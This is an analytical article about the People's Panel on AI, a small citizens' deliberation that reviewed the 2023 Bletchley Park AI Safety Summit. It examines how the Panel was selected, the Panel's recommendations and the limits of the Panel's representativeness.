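# The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

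## The Bletchley Park summit and who was heard there

The People's Panel on AI was a group of 12 members of the public who spent four days in London in the week of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The campaign group Connected by Data organised the Panel, whose members were selected by lottery from across England (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*). They followed public events around the Summit, reviewed its published outputs and made seven recommendations.

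Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the Summit in June 2023 as the first major global meeting on AI safety. It focused on frontier AI, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The hosts concentrated on misuse, such as planning a biological or cyber attack with a model's help, and on loss of control over systems that people would want to follow their intentions. They hoped governments would agree on what the risks were and how to work on them together. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, 28 countries and the European Union signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, and attendees generally thought the meeting was a good first step.

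The UK government planned for around 100 participants. Its *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 27 other governments, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 bodies from industry, but no trade unions. Half of those from industry had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

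Alongside the Summit, partners from industry, universities and civil society ran the AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere in the UK from 30 October to 3 November that had no formal role in the Summit. The AI Fringe's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023* says the organisers wanted to widen the conversation beyond frontier AI and give a platform to communities that such debates had tended to leave out, and that they opened the discussions to the public.

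### Stakeholders and citizens

Governments that want outside views mostly rely on stakeholder engagement, which means consulting organisations and experts with an interest in the matter. In public deliberation, ordinary people learn about an issue, discuss it with a facilitator's help and try to reach considered judgements. Organisers often choose these people by sortition, a lottery usually stratified so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and region. A citizens' assembly is a larger and longer deliberation of this kind, often held at the request of a public authority.

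A union or charity arrives with a policy and staff who have followed the subject for years. Its members or trustees can hold those staff to account, and it will still be there to press its case the next year. Someone chosen by lottery has no mandate and no position to defend, and may know very little about the subject at first. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explains in its *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes* that individual citizens need time, information, resources and incentives to take part, whereas organisations already have resources and clear interests. It considers both kinds of participant equally important but advises against treating them identically.

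In practice the distinction can blur. Kahane, Loptson and colleagues (2013), who drew on a workshop of Canadian and Australian researchers and practitioners, call it complex and consider processes that combine the two roles. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm could be randomly selected for a citizens' assembly or speak for a union at a hearing, and would have a different role in each.

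Randomly selecting a small group is also a poor way to find people whom a technology has hurt. If one person in a hundred has suffered a particular harm from an AI system, a simple random group of 12 has about an 89% chance of including no such person (0.99^12 ≈ 0.89). Random selection is better suited to learning what a cross-section of the population thinks after it has had time to consider the matter.

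### The open letter of 30 October

Two days before the Summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of 48 British unions, which published the full text (TUC). The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. A few signatories had advised the government, including Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of its AI Council.

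The signatories objected to the guest list, writing that "communities and workers most affected by AI" had been marginalised and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They also thought the Summit focused too much on speculative "existential risks" from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules, while people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or being treated unfairly over a loan because of their postcode. The two complaints reinforce each other, because a meeting mainly about harms that have not yet happened has no victims to hear from, and the developers become the obvious people to consult.

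The letter called for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for a wide range of experts and for the communities most exposed to harm. It did not call for sortition. It mentioned the general public mainly as an audience that would "get the full picture" if those other voices were present. In the coordinators' press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, Cantwell-Corn went a little further and said that AI must serve the interests of the wider public.

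Complaints that "the public" was missing from Bletchley Park therefore conflate civil society organisations, affected communities and the general public, and the evidence differs for each. A selection of civil society organisations did attend. The guest list included the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, both of which had signed the letter. Affected communities, such as workers under algorithmic management, had at best indirect representation, and the general public had no seats of its own.

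Within a week of Sunak's announcement, a member of the House of Lords had already asked how the Summit would represent civil society, academia and "those who have experienced algorithmic harm". The minister replied on 21 June, mentioning key countries, leading technology companies and researchers first (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Public Sector*, 2023).

### The argument for including the public

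In *Let's give people power over AI*, written for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, Tennison and Davies make the organisers' case that decisions about AI at work and in communities should include everyone. The government had accepted some of the premises of this argument.

Frontier AI will change the lives of people who neither build it nor choose to use it. The UK government wrote that its safety "impacts us all" and was not merely a question for academics and technical experts.

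The next premise is that decisions about AI involve values as well as facts. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but biology cannot determine how long a useful medical tool should be delayed while companies reduce that risk. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology studies at University College London, has proposed judging AI by what the public thinks of its real-world implications: who benefits, who loses, and whether the technology is reversible. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Summit, made a similar point when he gave evidence to MPs on 8 November. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he describes access and control as "political, economic and societal questions" as well as technological ones.

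If values are at stake, it matters whose values they are. Companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and charities can only give their own account of what people want. Someone therefore has to ask people directly, which is worth doing only if they can form a sensible view in the time available. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that panellists could offer informed opinions after about six hours of discussion, though Connected by Data organised the panel and was judging its own project.

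Timing also matters because early meetings influence what later ones discuss, and people who join later will find much of the agenda in place. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who appeared beside Clifford, told the MPs that Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines" by hosting the first summit.

Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that members of the public belonged at Bletchley Park. A government can consult its citizens at home and then negotiate abroad on their behalf, which is how diplomacy normally works. Much therefore depends on whether the UK government had consulted the public.

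### The government's case

Places were scarce because Bletchley Park is a small venue and Clifford wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He restricted the corporate places to companies building the most powerful models and denied that this was a way to "pull up the drawbridge". He argued that companies whose systems might be dangerous should face scrutiny, which is hard to arrange if they do not attend.

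The narrow subject was deliberate too. The government acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation as risks, but thought existing international forums and each country's domestic policy were better places to deal with them, and did not want to duplicate that work. Speed was another consideration. Clifford told MPs that developers would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times the investment behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and that nobody could predict what they would be capable of. On that view, a meeting that covered every social effect of AI might have agreed on very little before the new models arrived. Sunak said that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over at present, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised.

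People who could not attend the summit could take part in a programme of engagement beforehand. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) reports 24 events, most of them attended by ministers. The partners included two national academies, the Royal Society and the British Academy, as well as the trade association techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations took part. Clifford answered questions from the public on X on 2 October, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, did the same on LinkedIn two weeks later. In a statement carried by Tech Monitor, Donelan said she wanted to keep the public "informed and invested in shaping our direction".

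The fullest official answer on public participation came from Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, in reply to a written question. The question asked about the government's plans for involving the public, the part citizens' assemblies might play in them, and the role of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. Camrose's reply of 26 October, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), did not mention citizens' assemblies. It cited more than 400 responses to a survey for the National AI Strategy and a consultation on the AI regulation white paper that drew responses from over 400 individuals and organisations. It also said that the Centre had recently held focus groups and "deliberative dialogues with diverse groups". These sessions are the best evidence on the government's side, because in them officials or their researchers talked with ordinary people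 about AI.

The questioner was Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, whose website includes the question (Chris Holmes's *Artificial Intelligence*). He was not satisfied, and in the week of the Summit he wrote in City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement* that the only open parts of the pre-Summit programme had been the sessions on X and LinkedIn. He wanted the government to try citizens' assemblies and the "alignment assemblies" that Taiwan used to gather citizens' views on AI online. Holmes had already raised the Taiwanese example in the Lords on 24 October, when he asked for far greater public engagement. Camrose began his reply by agreeing on the need for "maximum public acceptance", which is different from engagement (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 24th October 2023*, 2023).

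### How far the engagement reached

The Panel's organisers made the same objection more bluntly. Davies (2023) wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that the official engagement involved "few (if any)" direct discussions with members of the public. Davies had an interest in saying so, because the Panel existed to fill that gap, but the government's own descriptions largely support his claim.

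The OECD distinguishes three ways of recruiting participants: an open call, a closed call and a civic lottery. The pre-Summit roundtables were closed calls. The British Academy, for instance, describes its official event on AI and the public good as a private roundtable. The online sessions were open calls in which anyone in the world could ask a question, but asking a question falls well short of a discussion in which people learn about a subject and test their views on one another. The third item in the government's table of public engagement was a livestream of the keynote speeches. None of the official accounts mentions a lottery.

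The white paper consultation was open to individuals, and the Centre's dialogues may well have been good deliberation. But neither was about the Summit, and Camrose did not explain how their findings had affected its agenda. The government can fairly claim that it consulted stakeholders widely at short notice and studied public attitudes to AI in general. Its description of the pre-Summit events as a "truly inclusive public dialogue" is much harder to defend.

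Davies was less fair when he took the official summary to suggest countering public scepticism with a communication campaign about the benefits of AI. Some attendees did propose this, but the government presented their comments as participants' views, not as policy. The summary also reports that other attendees thought citizen engagement "central to gathering representative information" and stressed the importance of hearing public views.

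### Calls from inside the Summit

Twelve civil society organisations and individuals who attended the Bletchley Park summit, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, issued a joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. They mainly wanted governments to enforce existing laws and make independent testing compulsory. They added that only "a small subset" of the groups working on AI had been invited, and that they could not adequately convey the views of the communities that AI affects. Because they had been invited themselves, their complaint about affected communities is hard to dismiss as resentment at being excluded. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) nevertheless calls the talks "a broad and inclusive discussion".

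When an MP suggested to Mian that some organisations had felt left out, he replied that reports of a split between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about existential risk had been "massively oversold". The agenda partly supported him. One of the eight roundtables on the first day dealt with AI's effects on society, and Clifford described a demonstration there in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. This answers part of the letter's complaint about remote risks, but it doesn't show whether anyone had asked working-class people what they thought.

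Two of the roundtables ended with calls to hear from the public. Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on society. Its conclusions, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023), include a call for governments to involve "a wide cross section of citizens, including young people", for example in government advisory boards. The roundtable on the role of scientists, chaired by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, concluded, "We need to hear from the public". Neither call was binding, and the government, which published the summaries as chair of the Summit, stated that they were not UK policy. In October, Schaake had urged governments to hear from people already affected by AI, in The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023).

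Connected by Data later reported that Schaake had highlighted calls to bring randomly selected citizens into AI advisory bodies. The official summary refers more loosely to a wide cross section of citizens, which a government could assemble by appointment. Schaake may have been more specific when speaking. The Panel's members heard some of this on 2 November, when they gathered at the Digital Catapult in London to watch a recording of the plenary where the working groups had reported their conclusions.

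## Deliberative review: how the panel was chosen and how it worked

Connected by Data calls the Panel a deliberative review, meaning a short public deliberation that runs alongside an event and assesses it. Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director, had the idea after listening to a podcast on citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review. In Oregon, a small group of randomly selected voters studies a ballot proposal and writes a statement about it for other voters. Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes* recounts that Davies then circulated a rough concept note suggesting that citizens review the Summit and the AI Fringe.

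A survey collects opinions that people already hold, often from a thousand or more respondents. In a focus group, a researcher hears a handful of people's reactions in conversation, without requiring them to study the subject or agree on advice. Members of a citizens' assembly are expected to study the subject and agree on advice. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) gives typical figures of about 100 people and 20 days for an assembly.

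The Panel was closer in size to a citizens' jury, which *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) describes as 12 to 24 people who deliberate for two to seven days. It adds that juries work best when they have a clearly defined question to answer. The Panel's task was broader. According to Tennison and Davies, its members had to summarise what they learned, compare it with their hopes and expectations, imagine how people might take part in future decisions about AI, and make recommendations.

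Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI*, promised that this approach would "dig deeper than polling or public attitude surveys". It can bring out people's reasons, but it can't show how many others in the country would agree. According to Connected by Data's account of a follow-up discussion in March 2024, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, saw a place for large surveys and thought deliberation most useful where policymakers face trade-offs.

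Connected by Data organised the Panel and looked after its members. The Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, recruited them, and Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that specialises in public dialogue, facilitated the discussions. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder. Two Cambridge bodies, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, also contributed money, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. The advisory group included people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Kavli Centre and Milltown Partners, the company that ran the AI Fringe. Milltown's involvement probably made access easier, but it meant that the advisory group was not fully independent of the event the Panel would review.

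The project took six weeks from design to delivery. Macaulay (2025) recalls in *Weeknotes* that it had no funding at the start, and that she was still looking for meeting space a few days before the event because a venue had double-booked. The project is separate from Manchester Metropolitan University's People's Panel for AI. Latham and Crockett (2023) report in *Peoples Panel for Artificial Intelligence* that they recruited nine people from Greater Manchester for that panel to question businesses and researchers about their ideas.

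### How the lottery worked

The Sortition Foundation sent information about the Panel to an opt-in list of potential participants. More than 490 people expressed an interest, and the Foundation drew a random sample of 12 from them, stratified to meet set targets.

The targets covered age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, whether people lived in a rural or urban area, and how deprived that area was. The group had an even gender split and ranged in age from 22 to 70. Some members felt confident explaining how AI worked, and others were completely new to the subject. Tennison and Davies mention retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

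The 490 volunteers had on average about a 1 in 41 chance of selection, but their odds were probably not equal. The Ash Center's *Mini-Public Selection* (2023) explains that many different groups of 12 can meet the same targets, and that each method of choosing among them spreads the chances differently across the volunteers. Volunteers whose traits were rare in the pool would normally have had better odds than those whose traits were common.

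All the members came from England, although the panel was reviewing a UK government summit. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public describes them as coming from across the UK, but the organisers wrote in their bulletins that they came from England, and Macaulay says the brief was for a representative English sample with slightly more people from historically underrepresented ethnicities.

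The panel also lost a member. Twelve people joined the first online session, but the bulletin of 3 November thanks 11 by name, and later documents give the same number. Macaulay mentions that people dropped out after onboarding but doesn't explain why. Larger assemblies lose members too, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos et al., 2025) notes that earlier research on selection dealt only with the original panel and ignored later dropouts. In a group of 12, one departure is enough to upset an even gender split.

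### The programme

The members first met on 25 October, for two hours on Zoom. Some had used AI at work or planned holidays with ChatGPT, while others had never used an AI tool. Davies reports that many of their positive examples of AI came from healthcare, and that they were already asking about social media, manipulated information, jobs and whether AI could get into the wrong hands.

The panel members travelled to London on 31 October and spent the afternoon at the British Library, the hub of the AI Fringe. They heard Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, and Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times, followed by a panel on AI safety with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the MP Chloe Smith. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation then joined them for an hour of reflection. Members kept returning to familiar technology in the discussion. They asked, for instance,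 whether companies should change the default settings for smart-speaker recordings, and Davies thought such examples could guide rules for frontier AI.

On the morning of 1 November, the panel members tried out ChatGPT. In one session, a user asked who the prime minister was, and ChatGPT named Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year earlier. It gave January 2022 as the date of its last knowledge update.

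The members then visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, a cardboard pop-up where the public could talk to scientists working on AI (Accelerate Programme, *The Hopes and Fears Lab*). The Kavli Centre ran a special session for the Panel, with conversations on health, work, creativity and truth. Later that day, at a Fringe session on public voice, members asked whether everyone was approaching the matter the wrong way round and should start with what is good for society. They spent the evening discussing similar questions, such as how people want to work and whether they need schools. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, records some impatience with "progress for progress sake".

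The next day began with a Fringe session on the future of work. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) lists fellow speakers from the Institute for the Future of Work, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the CIPD, a professional body for human resources staff. The Panel watched the recorded Summit plenary at the Digital Catapult, then returned to the British Library to question four experts about who should do what in governing AI. The experts were Katie Arthur from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Martin Tisné from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, Abigail Gilbert from the Institute for the Future of Work, and Stilgoe. A public session on democracy followed, and the members finished by writing a "postcard from the future" about a 2028 in which AI was going well.

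The panel members spent the morning of 3 November drafting recommendations and listing what they had been glad to hear and what they had missed. At 13:30 they presented the results at Friends House in Euston to an audience in the room and online. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) names techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google among those who responded.

Hopkins Van Mil used flip charts and transcripts of the sessions to write a report of summary findings (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*). Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) also mentions a full panel report and the independent evaluation.

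### How representative 11 people can be

The organisers called the members "representative". The chapter on the Panel in the AI Fringe's report, which Connected by Data edited, also uses the word but adds that "no one group can speak for the entire public".

If a share *p* of the population holds a view, the probability that a simple random draw of *n* people includes nobody who holds it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a view that one person in ten holds and a group of 11, this is 0.9^11, or about 31%. The probability falls to about 1.5% for a group of 40 and about 0.2% for a group of 60. Brookings describes an American AI Assembly of 40 randomly selected residents, who met online over eight days.

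A small group can also include a range of views but in the wrong proportions. If a country is evenly divided on a question, a random group of 11 people will split 8 to 3 or more unevenly about 23% of the time. A show of hands in the Panel would therefore have been very weak evidence of national opinion.

Stratification helps with some of this. A simple random draw of 12 from a population with equal numbers of men and women produces six of each only 23% of the time, whereas a stratified draw can guarantee it. For opinions, the benefit depends on how closely they correlate with the traits used to stratify. Suppose that a fifth of the population lives in the countryside, and that half of these people hold the view but nobody else does. If two of the 11 seats go to rural members, the chance that no member holds the view falls from 31% to 25% (0.5^2), a small improvement for such a strong link.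 If the view is unrelated to the traits, the chance stays at 31%.

With twelve seats for England's nine regions, most regions can also have only one member, so each of those regions is represented by a single age, ethnicity and level of experience with AI.

The opt-in list introduces a bias that a larger panel would not remove. According to *From Clicks to Consensus*, organisers of larger deliberations usually invite between 10,000 and 30,000 randomly chosen people and hold the lottery among those who accept. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that only about 8 to 13% typically accept, so these assemblies also consist of volunteers, but the invitations at least go to a cross-section of the population. The Panel's members had volunteered twice, first for the list and then for the project, and Davies doesn't say how many people on the list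 received the message. Stratifying by familiarity with AI stopped technology enthusiasts from taking most of the seats, but it did not prevent people who like being consulted from doing so.

Practical support can bring in some volunteers who would otherwise stay away, but it can't reach people who never joined the list. Macaulay describes paying members for their time, posting printed documents to those who wanted them, and exchanging texts with someone who was nervous about going into London.

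The Scottish Centre for Administrative Data Research used the same recruiter for a public panel, this time with postal invitations. Its *Developing and re-shaping our public panel* says that a group of 18 to 24 people "can never represent the views of Scotland" but does offer a balance of demographics. That description would also fit the People's Panel. Its members were much more varied than the people who usually attend AI conferences, and Davies (2023) makes this more modest claim in *Weeknotes*, saying that sortition took his organisation beyond its own networks.

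### What the members learned

According to the AI Fringe chapter, people who knew little about AI on Monday could by Friday contribute insights that the debate would otherwise have lacked. This understates what some of them knew at the start, since the selection deliberately included people who were confident about explaining AI.

The evidence that members learned something is mostly quotations. One member was "still on the fence about AI" but had different hopes and concerns after the second day. Another had decided to embrace AI and learn about it "instead of ignoring it and hoping it will go away". A facilitator reported that some participants left with fewer fears and more confidence to challenge uses of AI that were against their interests. Janet, a member who spoke at the follow-up discussion, remembered people waking at 3am to write down questions for the next day. These accounts are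 believable and not uniformly enthusiastic, but the organisers and their partners chose which ones to publish.

The bulletins report no test of knowledge, and no question about attitudes that members answered both before and after the week. The closest thing is an exercise from the first Zoom call, in which members summed up their feelings about AI in one word. The bulletins don't mention a repeat. Tennison and Davies later wrote that the predominant emotion at the start was fear. The published word cloud is more mixed, with "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation" alongside "curious", "potential" and "intrigued".

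Deliberative polls address this problem by surveying participants before and after they deliberate. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes one that researchers held on AI in the public sector, using refugee reallocation, a welfare-to-work programme and parole as cases. Surveying the panel in this way could have shown which members changed their minds and about what, though with only 11 people it could not have shown much about the effect of deliberation in general.

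The members' actions are better evidence of their abilities than other people's comments. On their second day in London, they asked a question at the Fringe about starting from the good of society, which seriously challenged how the event had framed the subject. The question required no technical knowledge, though. Richard Milne of the Kavli Centre observed that such conversations are about people's lives, on which people are the experts, and hardly about AI at all. If he is right, the week is some evidence that ordinary people can quickly say useful things about the purposes of AI. The published accounts offer little evidence on whether they could also judge a technical dispute, such as how dangerous the next model might be.

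One of the lessons is also out of date. Many members were surprised to learn that ChatGPT had no live knowledge, and a facilitator concluded that "understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful". Tennison and Davies argued similarly, citing the chatbot's inability to answer questions about the day's weather. Chatbots can now answer such questions by searching the web. A model's training data still ends at some date, and it's still worth asking who selected it. But hope based on what a system can't do may not last once the system can do it, and a panel meeting today would need to learn about different limits.

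### Objections to the method

Six weeks is very little time to set up a deliberation, but a slower process would have missed the Summit. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitation, worried beforehand that the pace would not do deliberation justice. Afterwards she said that she had kept strictly to the principles of deliberation, that the speed had created momentum, and that she was trying to use "lightning deliberation" in other work. She was assessing her own firm's performance, but her change of mind is still some evidence that the fast pace worked.

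The haste still caused problems. Macaulay says the organisers were changing the sessions with a week to go. Members also had limited time to talk among themselves. Macaulay counts four deliberation sessions, and Connected by Data put the total at about six hours of discussion by the third day. Members spent most of the rest of the programme listening to other people.

Most of those other people were speakers the AI Fringe had chosen. Since the Fringe existed to widen the debate beyond frontier AI, the Panel heard a good deal about work, creative industries and democracy. This is partly a result of the format, because a review of an event has to work with the speakers at that event. Members also looked beyond the agenda, and complained that they had heard too little about climate change. The objection to relying on these speakers is stronger when the Panel gives advice on AI governance as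 a whole, because its members needed a balanced set of witnesses for that. The organisers themselves arranged a session on the roles of government, industry, academia and civil society, and none of its four experts came from an AI company.

The organiser's own position is a more difficult problem. Connected by Data campaigns for public participation. It had argued in written evidence to Parliament that AI regulation "must include a right of participation" for affected people, and it helped to coordinate the open letter criticising the Summit. It also stood to gain from a good result. Its *Public Voices in AI* says that the organisation won a later commission "following our success with the People's Panel on AI".

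The organiser left recruitment and facilitation to outside specialists, and there was an independent evaluator. These safeguards made it harder to pack the group or steer a discussion, but they didn't cover the brief, which asked members to imagine how the public might be involved in decisions about AI. Members had volunteered for the exercise, received that brief and attended a session on public voice, so it is not surprising that they recommended more participation. That recommendation is weaker evidence of what the public wants than their recommendations on subjects where the organiser had less at stake.

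Janet, a Panel member, recalled a session in which someone suggested that ordinary citizens can't understand AI. She expected the Panel to hear this repeatedly, but thought its members could still ask what the technology was worth and whether society wanted it.

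## The seven recommendations and their reception

On 3 November 2023, the Panel presented seven recommendations, which Davies says were meant for government, industry, civil society and academia. Three are about who should make decisions on AI, two are about helping people whose lives it changes, and two are about how organisations build and run it. The AI Fringe paper acknowledges that the members did not agree on every point, but does not say where they differed.

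### Who should decide

The Panel wanted a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, with regulatory cooperation that includes the Global South. For the UK, it recommended a system of governance "that places citizens at the heart of decision making". Roundtables of scientists, ethicists, industry, civil society and others would supply evidence to the government and citizens.

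The sources differ on what would happen next. In the text that Davies published on the day, government and citizens then "work with roundtables on decisions", which would keep industry present for the decision itself. In the version by Tennison and Davies, government and citizens "work together on decisions" and industry only provides evidence. The AI Fringe chapter on the Panel contains a looser request for citizen representation alongside the other groups. These versions would give the public quite different amounts of power, and none specifies who would prevail if citizens and ministers disagreed.

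The Panel also asked for a continued national conversation on AI and wanted to remain part of it. Members pointed out that citizens already do jury service, which involves "life-impacting and significant decisions". This comparison is a good answer to people who think the public can't handle difficult evidence, but a weaker argument for giving citizens authority over AI policy, because a jury applies existing law to a single case and doesn't write the law. Keeping the same 11 members would also make the Panel less like the public, because after a few years of meetings with officials and companies they would know far more about AI than their neighbours.

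### Training and the flight recorder

The Panel recommended raising awareness of AI in classrooms, homes, workplaces and communities, covering both its opportunities and risks such as addiction to social media. One member said teachers would need time and resources for this, and asked "where is this money going to come from?"

The Panel didn't answer that question for schools, but it did suggest a source of money for workers. It wanted a safe transition to working alongside AI, with training so that nobody is left behind, and proposed a "tax pot" for retraining that employers would pay into. It did not specify which employers would pay, how much, who would run the fund or whether self-employed people could use it. The basis of the charge matters because, if employers paid a fixed share of their wage bill, a firm that replaced half its payroll with software would halve its contribution, while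 a care home that had automated nothing would still pay in full. Charging employers based on their AI spending would avoid this but discourage useful applications.

The remaining two recommendations apply to the technology and the organisations behind it. One calls for inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves to "enhance and balance human needs". The AI Fringe chapter, which Connected by Data edited, describes this as the Panel's main challenge to governments and contrasts it with serving only industry's priorities. The recommendation itself doesn't mention governments or industry.

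The other calls for stakeholders to be transparent at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. An aircraft's recorder stores flight data that investigators can use after a crash to work out what happened. The AI version would protect a developer's intellectual property in normal times, but people could share its contents "openly when things go wrong". The AI Fringe chapter instead describes a tamper-proof audit trail for investigators and inquiries. That is a much smaller demand, because investigators can read a log without publishing it.

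Neither version makes clear what the recorder would store. Training data, safety test results and users' prompts would each help to explain different failures, and a log of prompts would contain a lot of private conversation. The Panel also didn't say who would hold the record or decide that something had gone wrong. An AI failure can be harder to notice than a plane crash. If a model turns down loan applicants because of their postcode, each applicant sees only their own refusal, and someone may need to read the record to find out that anything is wrong.

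### Social good, red lines and penalties

The members wanted to start from what is good for society rather than from technology, and this also affected how they judged particular uses of AI. Davies reports that when they discussed the creative industries, they doubted that faster scriptwriting or film-making was worth losing jobs or room for creativity. One member thought that what is good in the public sector "could be dangerous in the private".

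The Panel also discussed red lines. According to Davies, members thought AI should not increase inequality or division in society, undermine equality through profiling, or abuse personal data. They also thought it should not replace human contact where that is best for society, or take over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors. The rule about courts is specific enough to enforce, but the others depend on someone defining words like "abuse". Even so, according to the AI Fringe chapter, social media platforms already risk crossing these lines.

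Members wanted binding law with consequences for companies that break it. They looked to the European Union's plans and questioned why the UK was not developing stronger rules of its own. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one of them asked. Yet none of the seven recommendations mentions penalties or binding law, although this was one of the Panel's firmest demands.

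Penalties do appear in the "postcard from the future", in which members imagined 2028 if AI was going well. Connected by Data published it in full. Besides laws with serious consequences, it describes:

- individualised education, and enough teaching about AI that the future isn't frightening
- progress in cancer research and automated prescriptions
- cheaper transport, with the option of automated cars
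- better crop rotation and less hunger
- affordable housing, with the help of AI that analyses land use
- a better balance between work and life, with support for people who lose their jobs
- less time on screens, and more independence for people with limited mobility

Most of these are specific uses of AI in public services and everyday life. Several, such as affordable housing, depend at least as much on political decisions as on AI.

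### The verdict on the Summit and the AI Fringe

On the last morning, members listed what they had been glad to hear during the week and what they had wanted to hear more about. They were pleased with the attention to creative industries, education, jobs and elections, and the emphasis on regulation and governance. They also welcomed hearing about the politics of AI and learning that "not everyone thinks this is a good idea".

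The panel members had heard too little about AI and the climate, the power that technologists hold, and current harms, particularly from social media. They also wanted to hear more about how citizens should be involved.

Some of this matches the open letter of 30 October, which criticised the Summit for concentrating on speculative existential risks. But the Panel also welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's acknowledgement that AI safety matters, and the comparisons with safety systems for nuclear power and airlines. It complained that it had not heard enough about practical safety systems to deal with AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

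This fits poorly with two passages in the AI Fringe paper. The industry chapter, edited by the AI company Faculty, accepts that existential risks are important but places them outside "the general public's sphere of influence", whereas the Panel's members evidently thought catastrophic misuse did concern them. The chapter on the Panel argues that government policy should be judged on whether AI delivers public good, not on whether the worst harms were prevented, but the members' own list suggests they wanted both.

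### Would any such panel have asked for participation?

A call for more participation was predictable given the organisers' brief, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public wants. Suppose a panel with this brief would recommend more participation 95% of the time if the wider public wanted it, and 80% of the time if the public didn't. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then raise their estimate that the public wants it from 50% to only about 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). The percentages are invented, but the estimate will change little whenever a panel is likely to give the same answer either way.

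Tennison and Davies write that many of the recommendations reflect members' experience on the Panel. Taking part may have shown members the value of participation, or the format itself may have led them to endorse it. The published accounts don't show which.

The objection applies most strongly to the recommendations for a global body that includes citizens, a role for citizens in UK governance, and a continued conversation. It applies to some extent to the call for inclusive collaboration, and hardly at all to the recommendations on awareness, training and the flight recorder.

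Speakers can also prompt ideas. Members attended a session on the future of work the day before they drafted their recommendation on training, and the airline comparisons may have suggested the flight recorder. Their worries about jobs and social media are more likely to be their own, since they raised both on the first Zoom call, before attending any events. The Panel is therefore better evidence that its members cared about work and social media than that the public wants a role in AI governance.

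### What happened to the recommendations

The first responses were warm. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the trade association techUK, told the Panel at its presentation that this had been the week's most important AI event for him to attend. He thought some of the points were already part of the debate and that the crucial one was the need to involve people. Davies asked the audience whether they could commit to championing any of the recommendations, but the bulletins don't report a specific commitment from the organisations that responded.

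techUK did give the Panel another audience. At its Digital Ethics Summit on 6 December, techUK (2023) scheduled a 30-minute session with the Panel straight after the welcome, and two members, Janet and Sharif, spoke. The people attending included lawyers, academics and policymakers, according to Davies (2023), in *Digital Ethics Summit 2023*.

In early 2024, the AI Fringe paper printed the recommendations in full. Its civil society chapter also quoted the one about citizens in UK governance to support its case for public participation. Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute both contributed to that chapter, so the citation came from the Panel's own partners. The paper's foreword says the government's response to its AI white paper consultation reflected some issues raised at the Fringe, including bias, privacy and skills. The foreword doesn't credit the Panel, and its examples don't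 include public participation.

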